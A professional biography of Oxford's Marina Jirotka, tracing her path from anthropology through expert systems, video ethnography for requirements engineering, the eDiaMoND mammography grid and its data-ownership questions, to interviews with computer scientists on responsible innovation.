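# Marina Jirotka: a professional biography

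## Education, university posts and the fields she entered

Marina Jirotka is Professor of Human Centred Computing at the University of Oxford and a fellow of St Cross College. Human centred computing is research on how computer systems affect people and how to design them around people's needs. Jirotka trained as a social scientist, moved into computing in the 1980s, and became known for watching people at work to find out what a computer system should do for them. She later turned to responsible innovation, which means anticipating a new technology's effects, and involving the people affected, while it is still in development. She and the roboticist Alan Winfield also proposed the "ethical black box", a recorder that would help investigators work out what a robot did before an accident.

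### From anthropology to artificial intelligence

Jirotka took a BSc in social anthropology and psychology at Goldsmiths College, London, from 1982 to 1985. The dates come from *Marina Jirotka*, a short CV on the website of the University of Oxford's software engineering programme. She has said in more than one interview that she wanted to know why people do what they do, and anthropology offered a way to find out by living among them for a while and watching them.

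Jirotka came to computing by chance. She saw a newspaper advertisement for a conversion course that taught graduates of other subjects about computers and artificial intelligence, according to Whitebloom's University of Oxford profile, *Professor Marina Jirotka, the accidental computer expert*. She enrolled and was one of three women on the course. "It was the first time I'd ever touched a computer," she recalled in *Marina Jirotka*, another Oxford profile, from a series on women in AI.

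Jirotka then took a master's degree in Computing and Artificial Intelligence at South Bank in 1986–87, passing with distinction. She told Whitebloom that its subject was knowledge-based systems. A knowledge-based system, also called an expert system, has two parts. One is a store of facts and rules about a subject, which the builders take from experts or manuals and write in a form that a computer can process. The other is a general program that applies the rules to a particular case and draws conclusions. The program doesn't learn, so the system depends on people writing down what the experts know. Jirotka later came to doubt how much of that knowledge exists in anyone's head in a form ready to be written down.

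### The benefits project at Surrey

Her first academic job was a research fellowship at the University of Surrey, from 1987 to 1991. She told Whitebloom that she worked there on a large government programme to help people with benefit claims, which had separate systems for policymakers, benefits staff and claimants. Whitebloom does not name the programme, but it was almost certainly the DHSS Demonstrator, named after the Department of Health and Social Security, which then ran the British benefits system. Cordingley and Gilbert (1987) described the project from Surrey's perspective in *Alvey DHSS Demonstrator*, and the university, years and three kinds of user match Jirotka's account.

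The idea at Surrey was older than the programme. Nigel Gilbert, a sociologist there with an engineering degree, described its origin in an interview, Archives of IT's *Professor Nigel Gilbert* (2024). A colleague who taught social workers had complained that benefits were so complicated that poor people did not know what to apply for or whether they were receiving the right amount. Gilbert wrote a program to calculate benefits, partly, he admitted, because he wanted the university to buy him a microcomputer. He tested it on claimants in a portacabin in Brighton, where he first had to explain what a computer was and how to type. Newspapers reported on the work, and a minister, Lynda Chalker, summoned him to Westminster. In March 1982 she told the House of Commons that her department was developing an experimental machine for the public from the Surrey design, and that she expected development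 and trials to cost about £80,000, excluding staff time (Hansard, 1982).

The Alvey Programme brought much larger sums. The government had set it up to fund advanced computing when Japanese firms seemed to be taking over the industry. One of its big demonstration projects was to show what AI could do for an organisation whose work is governed by legislation, with the DHSS as the test case. The computer company ICL prepared a bid and asked Gilbert for a more sophisticated version of his program, so that the project would help ordinary people as well as civil servants. His share was £750,000 over five years, which his vice-chancellor told him was the largest research grant Surrey had ever received. It paid for six researchers and several Xerox workstations with large graphic screens, which were extraordinary at the time. The other partners were the software firm Logica, Imperial College and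 the University of Lancaster. Jirotka arrived about halfway through the project.

Two papers from the Imperial College team help to explain why there were three systems for one body of law. That law mostly concerned Supplementary Benefit, a payment to people whose resources fell short of their needs. In *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues put the Act and its regulations at some 600 pages. The clerks who assessed claims had no legal training and worked from an official handbook of about the same size. A system for clerks therefore had to contain the procedures and local guidelines they were obliged to follow, and its builders started from the handbook.

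A claimant, by contrast, wants to know which of many benefits might apply to her and whether a claim is worth making. The system for claimants could leave out most of the clerks' procedures, but it had to cover more of the law. It also needed information not found in any statute: the department's current view on doubtful questions, which sorts of claim had succeeded before, and how likely the present claim was to succeed. Its builders worked from welfare advisers' handbooks.

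The policymakers' system was different again, because its users wanted to change the rules. Bench-Capon (1987), in *Support for Policy Makers*, gave examples of how a knowledge-based system works. One rule set out who qualified for the short-term rate of Supplementary Benefit. Among other things, the person had to be at least 16, live normally in Great Britain, have capital below £2,500 and not be in full-time education. A woman living with a partner could not qualify. Another rule calculated the amount by subtracting the person's resources from their requirements. The prototype had about 130 rules of this kind, equivalent to some 1,500 simple if-then statements.

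The program narrowed down possibilities, starting from the assumption that a person's age lay between 0 and 137. If the person was of pensionable age, it deduced an age of at least 60, because women then reached pensionable age at 60. If the person was also a man, it raised the minimum to 65. An official considering a rule change could use the program to trace how the change would affect a whole class of people, including effects the official might have missed. The official still had to decide whether those effects were acceptable, and Bench-Capon was firm that nobody intended the machine to make policy. The prototype was also simplified and covered only single people who had no dependants.

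The surviving accounts do not make clear what Jirotka did on the project. Gilbert does not mention her in the interview. Whitebloom says Jirotka's training in psychology helped "enormously" in designing a system for people who mostly had no computer at home. This is plausible given what had happened in the Brighton portacabin.

The demonstrators were research exercises, and nobody planned to put them into service as they stood. Gilbert thought the work was ahead of its time and that the civil servants were not ready to take it over. He also thought that much of it probably had an influence ten or twenty years later, but he gave no example, and he had held the grant himself.

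### Oxford and St Cross

Jirotka next worked at Oxford's computing laboratory as a researcher in requirements engineering, the part of software development that establishes what a system must do, for whom and under what conditions. The usual date for the move is 1991, the year her Surrey post ended, and *On the Social Organisation of Organisations* (Jirotka, Gilbert and Luff, 1992) gives an Oxford address for her. However, the CV on Oxford's software engineering site starts her post as senior researcher only in 1993. She held that post until 2001. In the meantime she wrote a doctoral thesis with support from the telephone company BT, and Oxford awarded her the DPhil (its PhD) in 2000. She was also a fellow of the Smith Institute from 2000 to 2003.

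She became a university lecturer in 2003, reader in 2008 and professor in 2014. Oxford's pages confirm the order of these posts better than the years. The software engineering site lists her as University Lecturer in Requirements Engineering. A departmental news item, the University of Oxford's *Marina Jirotka appointed as ESRC's National Strategic Deputy Director of e-Social Science*, describes her as a reader, and *Dr Marina Jirotka*, a biography from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), dates the deputy directorship to October 2009. She was therefore a reader by then at the latest, which is consistent with 2008, when Oxford held one of its rounds for awarding such titles.

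A university lecturer at Oxford had a regular teaching and research post, at the grade now called associate professor. Reader was a rank between that grade and full professor, and the university gave it as a title to academics whose research had won recognition elsewhere. Oxford no longer awards it, according to the University of Oxford's *Academic posts at Oxford*. Some Oxford professors hold a chair, which is usually a permanent post that the university fills again when the holder leaves. Others are associate professors who have received the title of professor for their distinction. The new title doesn't change their duties, although it can bring an allowance, according to the University of Oxford's *Recognition of Distinction*. Jirotka's professorship is probably a title of distinction, since she was already in post as a lecturer and Oxford conferred such titles in 2014.

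Every academic post at Oxford also comes with a college affiliation, and Jirotka is a governing body fellow of St Cross. St Cross College's *Professor Marina Jirotka* and her department's page, the University of Oxford's *Marina Jirotka*, both date her election to 2004. Other sources sometimes give 2003, but these two pages are better evidence.

A fellow is a senior member of a college, and a governing body fellow helps run it. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 11 of 2002* (2002), the governing body of St Cross admits students, appoints the college's officers and makes its by-laws, though the university's Council must approve the by-laws and the terms of the officers' appointments. Most members of the governing body are there because of their university jobs. St Cross College's *Fellowship By-Laws* provide for "Official Fellows", whose university appointments entitle them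 to a fellowship for as long as they hold the appointment. Electing a fellow normally requires two-thirds of the votes. The college doesn't pay its fellows unless it decides otherwise, but it gives them some free meals. At many Oxford colleges, fellows also spend hours each week teaching undergraduates in very small groups. St Cross has no undergraduates, and lecturers who are fellows of such colleges usually do more teaching in their departments instead.

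### Three fields

Jirotka described the Oxford job to Whitebloom as understanding what people want, then designing systems to support it. Requirements engineers write down what they find as a specification. Programmers build to the specification, and testers check the program against it. A program can pass every check and still be useless if the specification was wrong. Asking people what to put in the specification is not enough, because, as Jirotka said, "People may not know what they want from a system." She therefore watched what they did and worked out from that what they needed. She and the computer scientist Joseph Goguen edited an early book on the subject, *Requirements Engineering* (1994).

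The problem gets harder when a system has to serve several people at once. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) is the study of how people work together and how computer systems can support them. Researchers in the field ask how shared work differs from work done alone, and how designers should build software that will change the relations between colleagues. The 1992 paper, which Jirotka had begun at Surrey on a project that BT supported, appeared in the first volume of the field's journal. In it, Jirotka and her colleagues reviewed the main theories of what an organisation is and considered what sort of software each would lead to. They argued that many designers had adopted the picture in the organisational chart, where each person has a role, each role has its tasks, and authority runs downwards.

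Their example of where this leads was a system called Cosmos. Its designers let an office define roles, attach tasks to each role, and fix which messages could pass between them and in what order. For writing a report, the roles included an Author and a Line Manager, and the Author had to send the report to the Line Manager before the Line Manager could send back an authorisation. An office manual might describe the job this way, and the software enforced it. When a short report grew into a long document with several sections, users could not easily redefine the tasks. They also could not use Cosmos to tell a colleague that something would be late, because nobody had defined a message for that, so they had to send an ordinary email. The evidence is slight, a personal communication from the researcher John Bowers that users found Cosmos too rigid, but anyone who has used office software can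 easily recognise the fault.

Involving users in a system's design does not guarantee that they will use it. Jirotka and colleagues cited a case in which architects and surveyors in one practice helped design a system for communicating with each other, then did not use it. The researchers who had studied the case suspected that the design had ignored how the two professions dealt with each other from day to day. People are often poor at describing such things because they do them without thinking.

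Ethnography might fill this gap. It is a research method from anthropology in which the researcher observes people at length in their own setting. In an office, this means sitting with the staff for days or weeks and noting who asks whom for what, when they glance at a neighbour's screen, and what they do when the official procedure does not fit the case. The method suits a view of knowledge quite different from the one behind the systems Jirotka had studied at South Bank. In the interview for Oxford's series on women in AI, she said that knowledge is "not just residing in the head", because people produce it together as they deal with one another. However, the method is slow, and its descriptions still have to be turned into designs, a step that Jirotka and her co-authors counted among the field's unsolved problems in 1992.

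## Studying people at work to decide what a system should do

### Typed messages and theories of the office

Jirotka's early papers grew out of her work at Surrey with Nigel Gilbert and Paul Luff, another researcher in the sociology department. *Participation frameworks for computer mediated communication* (Jirotka, Luff and Gilbert, 1991) dealt with people who communicate by typing messages to one another. Earlier studies of such communication had produced findings that seemed to conflict. Jirotka, Luff and Gilbert suggested that the medium might explain the conflict, because its users have to treat what they read and write as both conversation and text.

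In conversation, listeners nod or look puzzled, and the speaker adjusts in mid-sentence. Letter writers don't expect such feedback as they write. A typed exchange can move as quickly as conversation but without these reactions, so a pause might mean that the other person is thinking, disagrees or has left the desk. Jirotka and her co-authors closely examined exchanges on one system and argued that researchers needed a more detailed account of speakers, hearers and the feedback between them.

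They looked for it in the work of Erving Goffman, a sociologist of face-to-face encounters. Goffman's "participation framework" distinguishes the people a speaker is addressing from those who are part of the group but not addressed and those who merely overhear. His "production format" makes similar distinctions about the speaker, since the person who utters some words may not have composed them and may be speaking for somebody else. The paper offered only a preliminary view of how CSCW could use these ideas, but overhearing became important in later studies of control rooms.

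In a more ambitious 1992 article on organisations, Jirotka and colleagues argued that every computer system contains some view of what an organisation is. The designer often hasn't stated this view, and it may become apparent only when users run into trouble. They used Cosmos, the system that held office workers to fixed roles, as their example of a design based on the organisational chart. They then discussed the views that later theorists had proposed, partly in reaction to one another, and the software that suited each.

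On one such view, an organisation really runs on friendships and informal contact. Software could support this contact too, and the article retold the psychologist Shoshana Zuboff's account of the Computerized Coffee Break, a message board that workers in one company set up as a substitute for chatting in the hallway. It did well until managers joined. Unlike hallway talk, the messages stayed on the system, and some managers logged in with their secretaries' passwords to read them. They sent transcripts and participants' names to the heads of divisions, and the Coffee Break soon ended.

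Another view treated organisations as processors of information. It led to software meant to help groups make decisions rationally, which users praised but few organisations adopted. It also led to Information Lens, a program that let people write rules for sorting their electronic mail. Its designers expected the rules to run automatically, but users tended to wait until the mail had arrived and then apply a rule by hand when they thought they needed it.

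The article ended with ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies the practical methods by which people make their actions orderly and understandable to one another. Its founder, Harold Garfinkel, wanted researchers to examine those methods directly instead of explaining conduct with ready-made concepts such as "role" or "efficiency". Jirotka and her colleagues described a study that had followed invoices through a firm's accounts office. Staff could tell what stage an invoice had reached by where it lay and by the stamps and notes on it. The arrangement of the furniture showed who did what, and everybody could see when one person was covering for another because things moved. An engineer who replaced the paper with a database would remove these signals without knowing they had existed.

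### The dealing room

The City of London had good reason to be interested in this kind of research. The Stock Exchange had commissioned a system called TAURUS to replace trading on paper, but as it neared completion its builders found that it would not meet its users' needs. *Technology and social interaction* (Heath, Knoblauch and Luff, 2000) reports that TAURUS was cancelled after an estimated £400 million had been spent.

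BT wanted to sell the City something smaller, a voice recognition system for recording trades. Dealers wrote each agreed trade on a paper ticket, and BT was developing the system so that they could record trades faster. WatersTechnology's *Umecorp Seeks To Integrate Voice Systems In Trading*, a trade press report on similar products, described how this "deal capture" worked. A trader or clerk spoke the details of the trade. The system turned each word into a digital signature, compared it with stored signatures, and passed what it recognised to the program that tracked the firm's holdings. Traders were wary because a trading room is noisy and a misheard figure can be expensive.

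A group of social scientists studied how recording a trade fitted in with everything else dealers were doing, rather than the engineering problems of noise and accuracy. Christian Heath, a sociologist who had studied speech and body movement in medical consultations, was first author of the main paper, *Unpacking Collaboration*, with Jirotka, Luff and Jon Hindmarsh. They used video to study share trading in a securities house in the City and presented the work at a conference in Milan in 1993. A journal version followed in 1994. Jirotka was first author of a companion paper with Luff and Heath, *Requirements for Technology in Complex Environments* (1993), on what the findings meant for new technology.

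Heath and his colleagues began by noting that CSCW had produced impressive technology but very few successful applications. They thought this might be partly because researchers knew little about how people actually cooperate. In the dealing room, they concentrated on particular tasks and on how dealers combined individual and joint activity. They treated even work that looks solitary, such as a dealer's telephone call, as part of what was going on among the dealers. They concluded that CSCW needed to rethink some of its central concepts.

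"Task" was probably one of them. Designers usually assumed that a task belongs to one person, who performs it by applying knowledge or carrying out a role. Heath and colleagues later grouped trading rooms with airports, newsrooms and railway control rooms as places where this assumption fails. The clearest example comes from the London Underground control rooms, which Heath and Luff had also studied. When trains run late, a controller has to reschedule them, which staff call "reformation". Although this is officially the controller's job alone, the controller talks through the changes aloud, addressing nobody, and colleagues who are busy with other things pick up what they need. Controllers do something similar on the radio, pronouncing certain words to a driver so that others in the room will overhear. In an emergency, staff have no time to brief each other but must all work from the same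 version of events.

If dealers rely on overhearing as controllers do, voice recognition could fail even when it recognises every word correctly. Colleagues at the desk would hear a dealer dictating a trade and might mistake it for news or an offer. Dictating could also keep the dealer from talking to the next caller. The system could use speech from the telephone call instead, but two people who deal with each other every day may leave out details they both know, and the system would miss them.

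Paper records raised a similar problem. British doctors kept using paper record cards for years after their practices had bought computers, and Heath and Luff's research suggested why. A doctor could word a handwritten note to hint to the next doctor at something too delicate to state. The computer required entries in a fixed form, so these hints were lost. People at a trading desk may also learn more from a paper ticket than the price and the quantity.

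In *Marina Jirotka, Professor of Human Centred Computing*, a profile in the University of Oxford's women in AI series, Jirotka recalled that watching traders showed the team where BT's technology might succeed or fail. This is her own recollection, decades later, and it is unclear whether BT changed the product as a result. In September 1996 BT filed a patent application, with Reeder, Fisher and colleagues as the inventors, for a device that picked out the details of a transaction from speech on a dealer's telephone. Such a device would spare the dealer the dictation, but no evidence connects it with the dealing-room study.

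### From recording to requirement

Video-based ethnography begins with ordinary fieldwork, in which the researcher learns the jargon, who is responsible for what, and what the screens display. Without this knowledge, a recording of a trading room is mostly unintelligible. The researcher then films people doing their usual work, because a staged demonstration would show the official procedure, which the engineers probably have already.

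The researcher then chooses a short stretch of tape, perhaps only a few seconds, and transcribes it closely. The transcript includes pauses, overlaps and drawn-out sounds as well as the words, along with the glances, gestures and keystrokes that accompanied them. Few people could write all this down as it happened, but with a recording the researcher can replay the moment and let colleagues challenge the interpretation.

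The researcher interprets what someone does on the tape by looking at what the people there did next. Suppose a controller mutters a train number and a colleague at once reaches for the telephone. The colleague has evidently taken the muttering as information, whatever the controller might say about it in an interview. One such moment could be an accident, so before calling it a practice, the researcher checks whether the pattern holds by looking for similar moments and for times when nobody responded and the controller had to repeat the number.

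In the last step, the researcher goes through the recorded moment again and asks how it would have gone with the proposed system in place, including what people could no longer see or hear and whether anything depended on it. The answer might lead to a requirement that an engineer can build to and a tester can check, such as "others at the desk must be able to tell that a trade is under way without asking".

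Jirotka put considerable effort into teaching the method to others. She wrote a report on it with Hindmarsh, *Video Based Requirements Elicitation* (1993), and a manual with Martin Aylett, *A Handbook for Video Based Requirements Elicitation* (1995). Oxford's records mark both as restricted, which probably made it harder for engineers elsewhere to adopt the method. *Ethnography by Video for Requirements Capture* (1995), a short conference paper she wrote with Heath and Luff, reached a wider audience. In 1998 she taught a tutorial on the method at a requirements engineering conference in Colorado Springs.

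### Joseph Goguen and the Centre for Requirements and Foundations

Studying people at work is a slow way to find out what they need, and a manager might reasonably ask why the analyst can't just interview them. In Jirotka's circle at Oxford, Joseph Goguen, her co-editor on the 1994 book, gave the fullest answer. Goguen (1941–2006), an American computer scientist, championed sociology even though he was best known for algebraic specification, in which a designer defines what a program must do by writing equations that it has to satisfy.

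Goguen and Jirotka both belonged to the Centre for Requirements and Foundations, a unit within the Programming Research Group at Oxford's computing laboratory. Its members used both social science and computing in their work on requirements engineering. Its publications in the early 1990s included Jirotka's review of theories of organisation and Goguen's survey of ways to find out what users need. BT supported some of the research, including Jirotka's doctorate and the Surrey project on interaction among several people that led to the 1992 article.

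Goguen wrote the survey, *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation* (1993), with the linguist Charlotte Linde, of the Institute for Research on Learning in Palo Alto. They reviewed the usual methods and found something wrong with each. Engineers who imagine what they would want in the user's place usually guess badly, because they are experts in computers and not in the user's work. Questionnaires assume that the people asking and answering share the same categories. Goguen and Linde reprinted an exchange in which an interviewer asked someone to choose between Republican, Democrat and Independent. The person answered "As a person", then a Christian, then one of Jehovah's Witnesses. In conversation the interviewer could have asked more about this, but the rules forbade it, and the reply was probably recorded as "Other".

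Open-ended interviews avoid that problem, but they rely on people being able to explain what they do. Most people can tie their shoelaces but very few can explain how, because they learned by being shown. Much skilled work depends on this kind of knowledge, which philosophers call tacit. Goguen and Linde's advice was "Don't ask people to describe activities that they do not normally describe", and they added that anyone who did ask should not believe the answers. Group discussions have the same problem, and junior staff may also not want to contradict their managers. Goguen and Linde preferred methods that analyse recordings of real talk and interaction, though they admitted that requirements engineers had hardly tried them. They accepted that an interview may be good enough for less detailed questions.

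The 1994 book *Requirements Engineering: Social and Technical Issues* argued that engineers have to deal with both kinds of issue. This went against the field's usual practice of modelling a system's technical functions and leaving the people who would use it under the heading of "non-functional" requirements. In one chapter, the sociologists examined how software engineers themselves worked.

Jirotka and Goguen (1994) wrote the book's thirteen-page *Introduction* together. The best-known phrase associated with the book comes from the title of a much longer chapter that Goguen wrote alone, *Requirements Engineering as the Reconciliation of Social and Technical Issues* (Goguen, 1994). In it, he gave engineers the job of bringing the social and technical sides together. Jirotka attempted something similar in her thesis, but she started from the social side.

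### A formal model of people working together

Oxford awarded Jirotka's doctorate in 2000 for her thesis, *An investigation into contextual approaches to requirements capture* (the library's record gives a copyright date of 2001). She again used trading rooms as her example, analysing how dealers produce their work from moment to moment. She then explored whether she could express some of her findings in formal notations that computer scientists had developed for sequential and communicating processes.

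The best-known notation of this kind is Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), which Tony Hoare, the head of the Programming Research Group, had devised. It describes a process by the events in which it can take part and the order in which they occur. An invented and very simple trade shows the idea:

DEALER = agree → write → pass → DEALER

CLERK = pass → enter → CLERK

The arrow means "and then", and the name at the end of each line means that the process starts again. The dealer agrees a trade, writes a ticket and passes it on. The clerk takes the ticket and enters it in the firm's records. The two processes run side by side and share one event, "pass", which can happen only when both are ready, so the clerk waits if the dealer has not finished writing.

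If voice recognition replaces the ticket, the dealer's line becomes "agree → speak → DEALER", but the clerk is still waiting for a ticket that will never come. Anyone could spot this clash in two lines, but in a model with dozens of events, a program can find clashes that a human reader would miss. Jirotka proposed using models in a similar way, to reveal the conflicts that a choice of technology would introduce. She also wanted the modelling to lead researchers back to the workplace, because people who try to write down exactly what happens soon discover what the fieldwork has not settled.

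Overhearing is much harder to model than handing over a ticket. A colleague may catch a remark or miss it, and the speaker carries on either way. A modeller can allow for both outcomes, but must decide in advance which remarks count as events. Ethnomethodologists hold that people settle what a remark counts as at the time, by how they respond to it. A formal model of a trading room therefore has to leave out part of what the video showed. Jirotka continued to work on the problem with Luff for several years after the thesis, in *Representing and Modeling Collaborative Practices for Systems Development* (Jirotka and Luff, 2002) and *Communicating Sequential Activities* (Jirotka and Luff, 2004), whose title plays on Hoare's *Communicating Sequential Processes*.

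### What engineers could use

Engineers complained that ethnographers gave them rich descriptions but little explicit guidance. Jirotka had already conceded much of this in 1992, when she, Gilbert and Luff wrote that the step from description to design was unsolved and that nobody yet knew whether a study of one workplace would help in designing for another. They saw some hope because studies of air traffic control and the Underground, and others by the American research centre PARC, seemed to be turning up similar patterns.

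A deeper difficulty they raised is that a field study can show that people rely on a practice, but not that a new system ought to preserve it or that it will survive once the system arrives. Dealers may shout across the desk because shouting works well, or because nobody has given them anything better. An engineer who preserved everything the ethnographer found would never change anything. Jirotka and her co-authors replied that respect for existing practice need not make a design conservative, because supporting what people already do may take radical new technology. That is fair, but the engineer must still decide which practices deserve support.

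The argument was still going on at the end of the decade. Dourish, a computer scientist, and Button, an ethnomethodologist, were trying to base system design on sociological accounts of action. In 2000, Heath and colleagues reported that researchers still disagreed about how requirements engineers could use ethnography.

Jirotka's thesis offered engineers the formal models and a set of "sensitivities", her term for matters an analyst should be alert to when looking at a workplace. A sensitivity to overhearing, for instance, would prompt the analyst to ask who else can hear a call and what they do about it. It would not tell the analyst what to build. This is less than the engineers wanted, though it may be as much as the method can supply, because so much depends on the particular workplace. Jirotka ended the thesis with the conditions that would have to hold before software developers could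 make such approaches part of their normal process, so she did not think they had done so yet.

In 2000, she and Lincoln Wallen, a logician at Oxford, published a chapter on developing methods for requirements engineering in *Workplace Studies*, a collection edited by Luff, Hindmarsh and Heath. Heath and colleagues cited it among the studies that had gone beyond rethinking how people use systems and had contributed to designing and assessing prototypes. A prototype makes the engineers' complaint easier to meet because the ethnographer can say what that system would disrupt in a particular room, and no longer has to produce general rules for design.

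By 2006 the dealing-room study was one of many of its kind. In *Supporting Requirements with Video-based Analysis*, Jirotka and Luff (2006) listed video studies that had supported the development of technology for control rooms, museums and healthcare. Jirotka had by then begun to work in healthcare. The list is good evidence that researchers found the method useful. It is harder to tell whether the method produced better systems, because that would require comparing them with similar systems whose designers had relied on interviews.

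## Medical data, responsible innovation and the Human Centred Computing group

### eDiaMoND and the reading of mammograms

Jirotka's next large project was eDiaMoND, the Digital Mammography National Database, on which she worked as a requirements engineer. Its users would be clinicians in different cities, some of whom might never meet, whereas the dealers she had studied sat within earshot of one another. The project was a flagship of British e-Science, also called e-Research, which is research that depends on shared computing networks and data. This field became her main subject from 2003.

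At the time, the National Health Service (NHS) invited women aged 50 to 64 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every three years. Most of the images were on film, and eDiaMoND's partners wanted to digitise them and link the screening units' collections through a "grid", which connects computers at many sites so that they work as one system. A unit short of radiologists could then send its images to readers elsewhere, trainees could practise on a large stock of cases, and researchers could look for patterns in the disease. The Register's *IBM, Oxford, UK Govt build massive data grid* (2002) reported hopes of connecting all 92 British screening centres, and later France, Germany and Japan. The pilot had four screening units and a budget of £4.1 million over two years.

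Jirotka did the fieldwork with Rob Procter, Mark Hartswood, Roger Slack and Alex Voss of Edinburgh, among others. *Working IT out in e-Science* (Hartswood, Jirotka and colleagues, 2005) describes how the researchers watched and filmed staff in screening units, held design meetings with clinicians and tried out prototype workstations with them.

Two radiologists read each mammogram, and the screening unit decides from their opinions whether to call the woman back for tests. The second opinion is only partly independent of the first, because both readers use the same paper form. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2020) reproduced one of these forms in *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI*. The radiographer who took the X-rays had noted a pain that the woman's doctor thought was muscular. The first radiologist had written "new" beside a feature, and the second had attributed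 it to hormone replacement therapy. Each could see what the others had noticed and how they had interpreted it. Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2002) had found in *Performance management in breast screening* that such notes also help units keep their readers' performance within acceptable limits.

Jirotka, Procter and colleagues (2005), in *Collaboration and Trust in Healthcare Innovation*, concluded that clinicians' trust in one another depends on this kind of visibility and accountability. This was a problem for the plan to send images to distant readers, because a radiologist in another city would receive the note but might not know who wrote it, or whether that person tended to be cautious. They did not rule the plan out, but argued that any such system would have to fit how clinicians already establish trust and look after patients' interests in their work.

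Computers can create the same difficulty. Procter and colleagues also described radiologists using a program that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram without giving reasons. The radiologists came up with their own explanations, based on what they had seen the program do before. One dismissed a mark as a flaw in the image because the program often marked the edge of the film. These explanations helped, but they could be wrong.

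### What the fieldwork could not settle

Nobody in the NHS had worked with a national archive of mammograms, so there was no existing practice to watch. Clinicians would agree on requirements in a workshop, then discover that they needed something else when they tried to do a job with the software.

The worst case was the form for entering data. Once staff began to use it, they wanted extra fields and different codes, but the developers could no longer change the design of the database because too many other parts of the system depended on it. The clinicians complained that the records did not reflect their practice, and the developers replied that the clinicians had had their chance to say so. Some developers had also declined to help work out the requirements and waited for a finished specification, which delayed important parts of the system.

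Hartswood, Jirotka and colleagues proposed "co-realisation", in which developers design, build and revise a system largely in the users' workplace. This is a plausible remedy for one hospital, but eDiaMoND had 12 sites, and putting developers in all the clinical ones for long periods would have been expensive. The project did not test the idea. As it went on, the technical partners concentrated on a few computing problems that mattered less and less to the clinicians. Some clinicians had expected a working system but were going to get a demonstration.

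### Who owns a mammogram?

The project needed real patients' images, and ethical approval for using them took eighteen months of the project's two years. Some of the images came from old collections that the clinics kept for training, and the team could not ask the women in them for consent.

Ownership caused a separate delay. Most of the clinics gave their images willingly, but one wanted a contract first, and the negotiations lasted more than a year. D'Agostino, Hinds and colleagues (2008) explained why in *On the Importance of Intellectual Property Rights for E-science*. Clinicians at the clinic had spent years helping their local university develop a computer tool for training radiologists, and they feared a company would put their images into a commercial version and sell it back to them. One member of the eDiaMoND team recalled asking the lawyers who owned the data and said that "they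 never came back with an answer".

Jirotka and several lawyers, including David Vaver and Giuseppina D'Agostino, studied the question in a year-long project that began at the end of 2004. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the public funder of social science, paid for it, and CSaP lists it among the projects Jirotka led. The team interviewed eDiaMoND's managers, clinicians and developers, read its contracts, and compared what people believed about ownership with the law.

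In British law the first owner of copyright is normally the creator of the work, or the creator's employer if the work was made as part of the job. A single mammogram record may involve three copyrights, in the image, in the notes on it and in the record as a whole. A collection of records can have a further copyright in its selection and arrangement, and whoever invested in assembling it may hold a separate "database right".

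Most of the people who made or scanned the images worked for NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, so the trusts probably owned the images. Ownership was less clear in other cases. For example, a clinical assistant paid by a university scanned films at a clinic, and her contract with the clinic did not mention intellectual property. She or the university might therefore own the digital copies, which nobody had intended. The main agreement between Oxford and the two largest commercial partners covered software but not medical data. Everyone could use the images during the project, but nobody had clear permission to reuse them afterwards. D'Agostino and colleagues reported that uncertainty over the databases had stalled further sharing.

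They considered three remedies:

- **Ownership by the trusts.** Standard contract terms would make the existing arrangement explicit.
- **Ownership by patients.** A collecting society, like those in the music industry, could pass on royalties when companies used their records.
- **Ownership by a national body.** One organisation would hold the rights and manage any commercial use.

The team preferred the first option for the short term because it needed no new law. Patient ownership ran against NHS policy, and some patients said they did not need it if the law protected their data well enough. National ownership would probably require legislation. Under the first option, researchers would still have to negotiate with each trust in turn, which would slow the building of a national database.

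### Posts in e-Research

The eDiaMoND work led to several appointments. In 2006 Jirotka became a James Martin Research Fellow, on secondment to the Oxford e-Research Centre, where she was also associate director. That year she also became an associate researcher of the Oxford Internet Institute. In 2007 she went to the University of California, Los Angeles, and to PARC on a fellowship to study how scientists share data. She also led research on making e-Science systems usable.

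In October 2009 the ESRC made her deputy director of its national programme in e-social science, under David De Roure, a computer scientist at Southampton. According to the University of Oxford, their task was to plan how British social scientists could use the new technologies.

### Asking computer scientists about responsibility

In eDiaMoND, questions of consent, ownership and trust came up when the project was already under way. Advocates of responsible innovation, also called responsible research and innovation, want researchers to raise such questions much earlier. The idea developed around nanotechnology and spread to fields such as synthetic biology. Its central difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but don't know what its effects will be, and by the time they do, it is hard to change.

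Jirotka brought the idea to computing through the Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in Information and Communication Technology (FRRIICT), a three-year project. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, paid for it. Jirotka led the project in collaboration with De Montfort University, where her main partner was Bernd Stahl. Grace Eden was the researcher at Oxford.

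They began by finding out what computer scientists thought their responsibilities were. In *Responsible Research and Innovation*, Eden, Jirotka and Stahl reported on 67 interviews, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Forty-eight were with academics in computing and related subjects, from doctoral students to professors. Eleven were with people from funding bodies, and the other eight with people from companies, charities and professional organisations. The team transcribed the recordings and sorted what people had said into themes.

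Most of the researchers thought they were already responsible. By this they usually meant that they obtained consent, protected personal data, kept their laboratories safe and produced results that others could reproduce. These all concern how a project is run, and few people had much to say about how the results might later affect society. One roboticist, whose robot could throw a ball six metres when earlier versions had managed one metre, said he was concerned with performance and that how others used the robot was not his job.

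Like him, other researchers who called their work "fundamental" tended to leave social effects to colleagues who designed applications. Yet many projects combined fundamental and applied work, and funders justified even basic research by its eventual benefits. Eden and colleagues pointed out that leaving social effects to applied researchers means they must deal with the consequences after others have made the important decisions.

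The grant system made matters worse by requiring applicants to describe the good their work would do but not the possible harm, and some feared they would lose funding if they mentioned harm. A professor of cybersecurity raised a harder objection, that if Britain declined to do some research on ethical grounds, other countries would do it anyway. Many interviewees resisted the questions at first, but by the end some admitted that nobody had asked them such things before.

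The interviews are fairly good evidence of people's perceptions, which the team was studying, although interviews are a poor guide to what people do at work, as Jirotka knew from requirements engineering. The sample was broad but covered only Britain and included few people from industry.

### From recommendations to a framework

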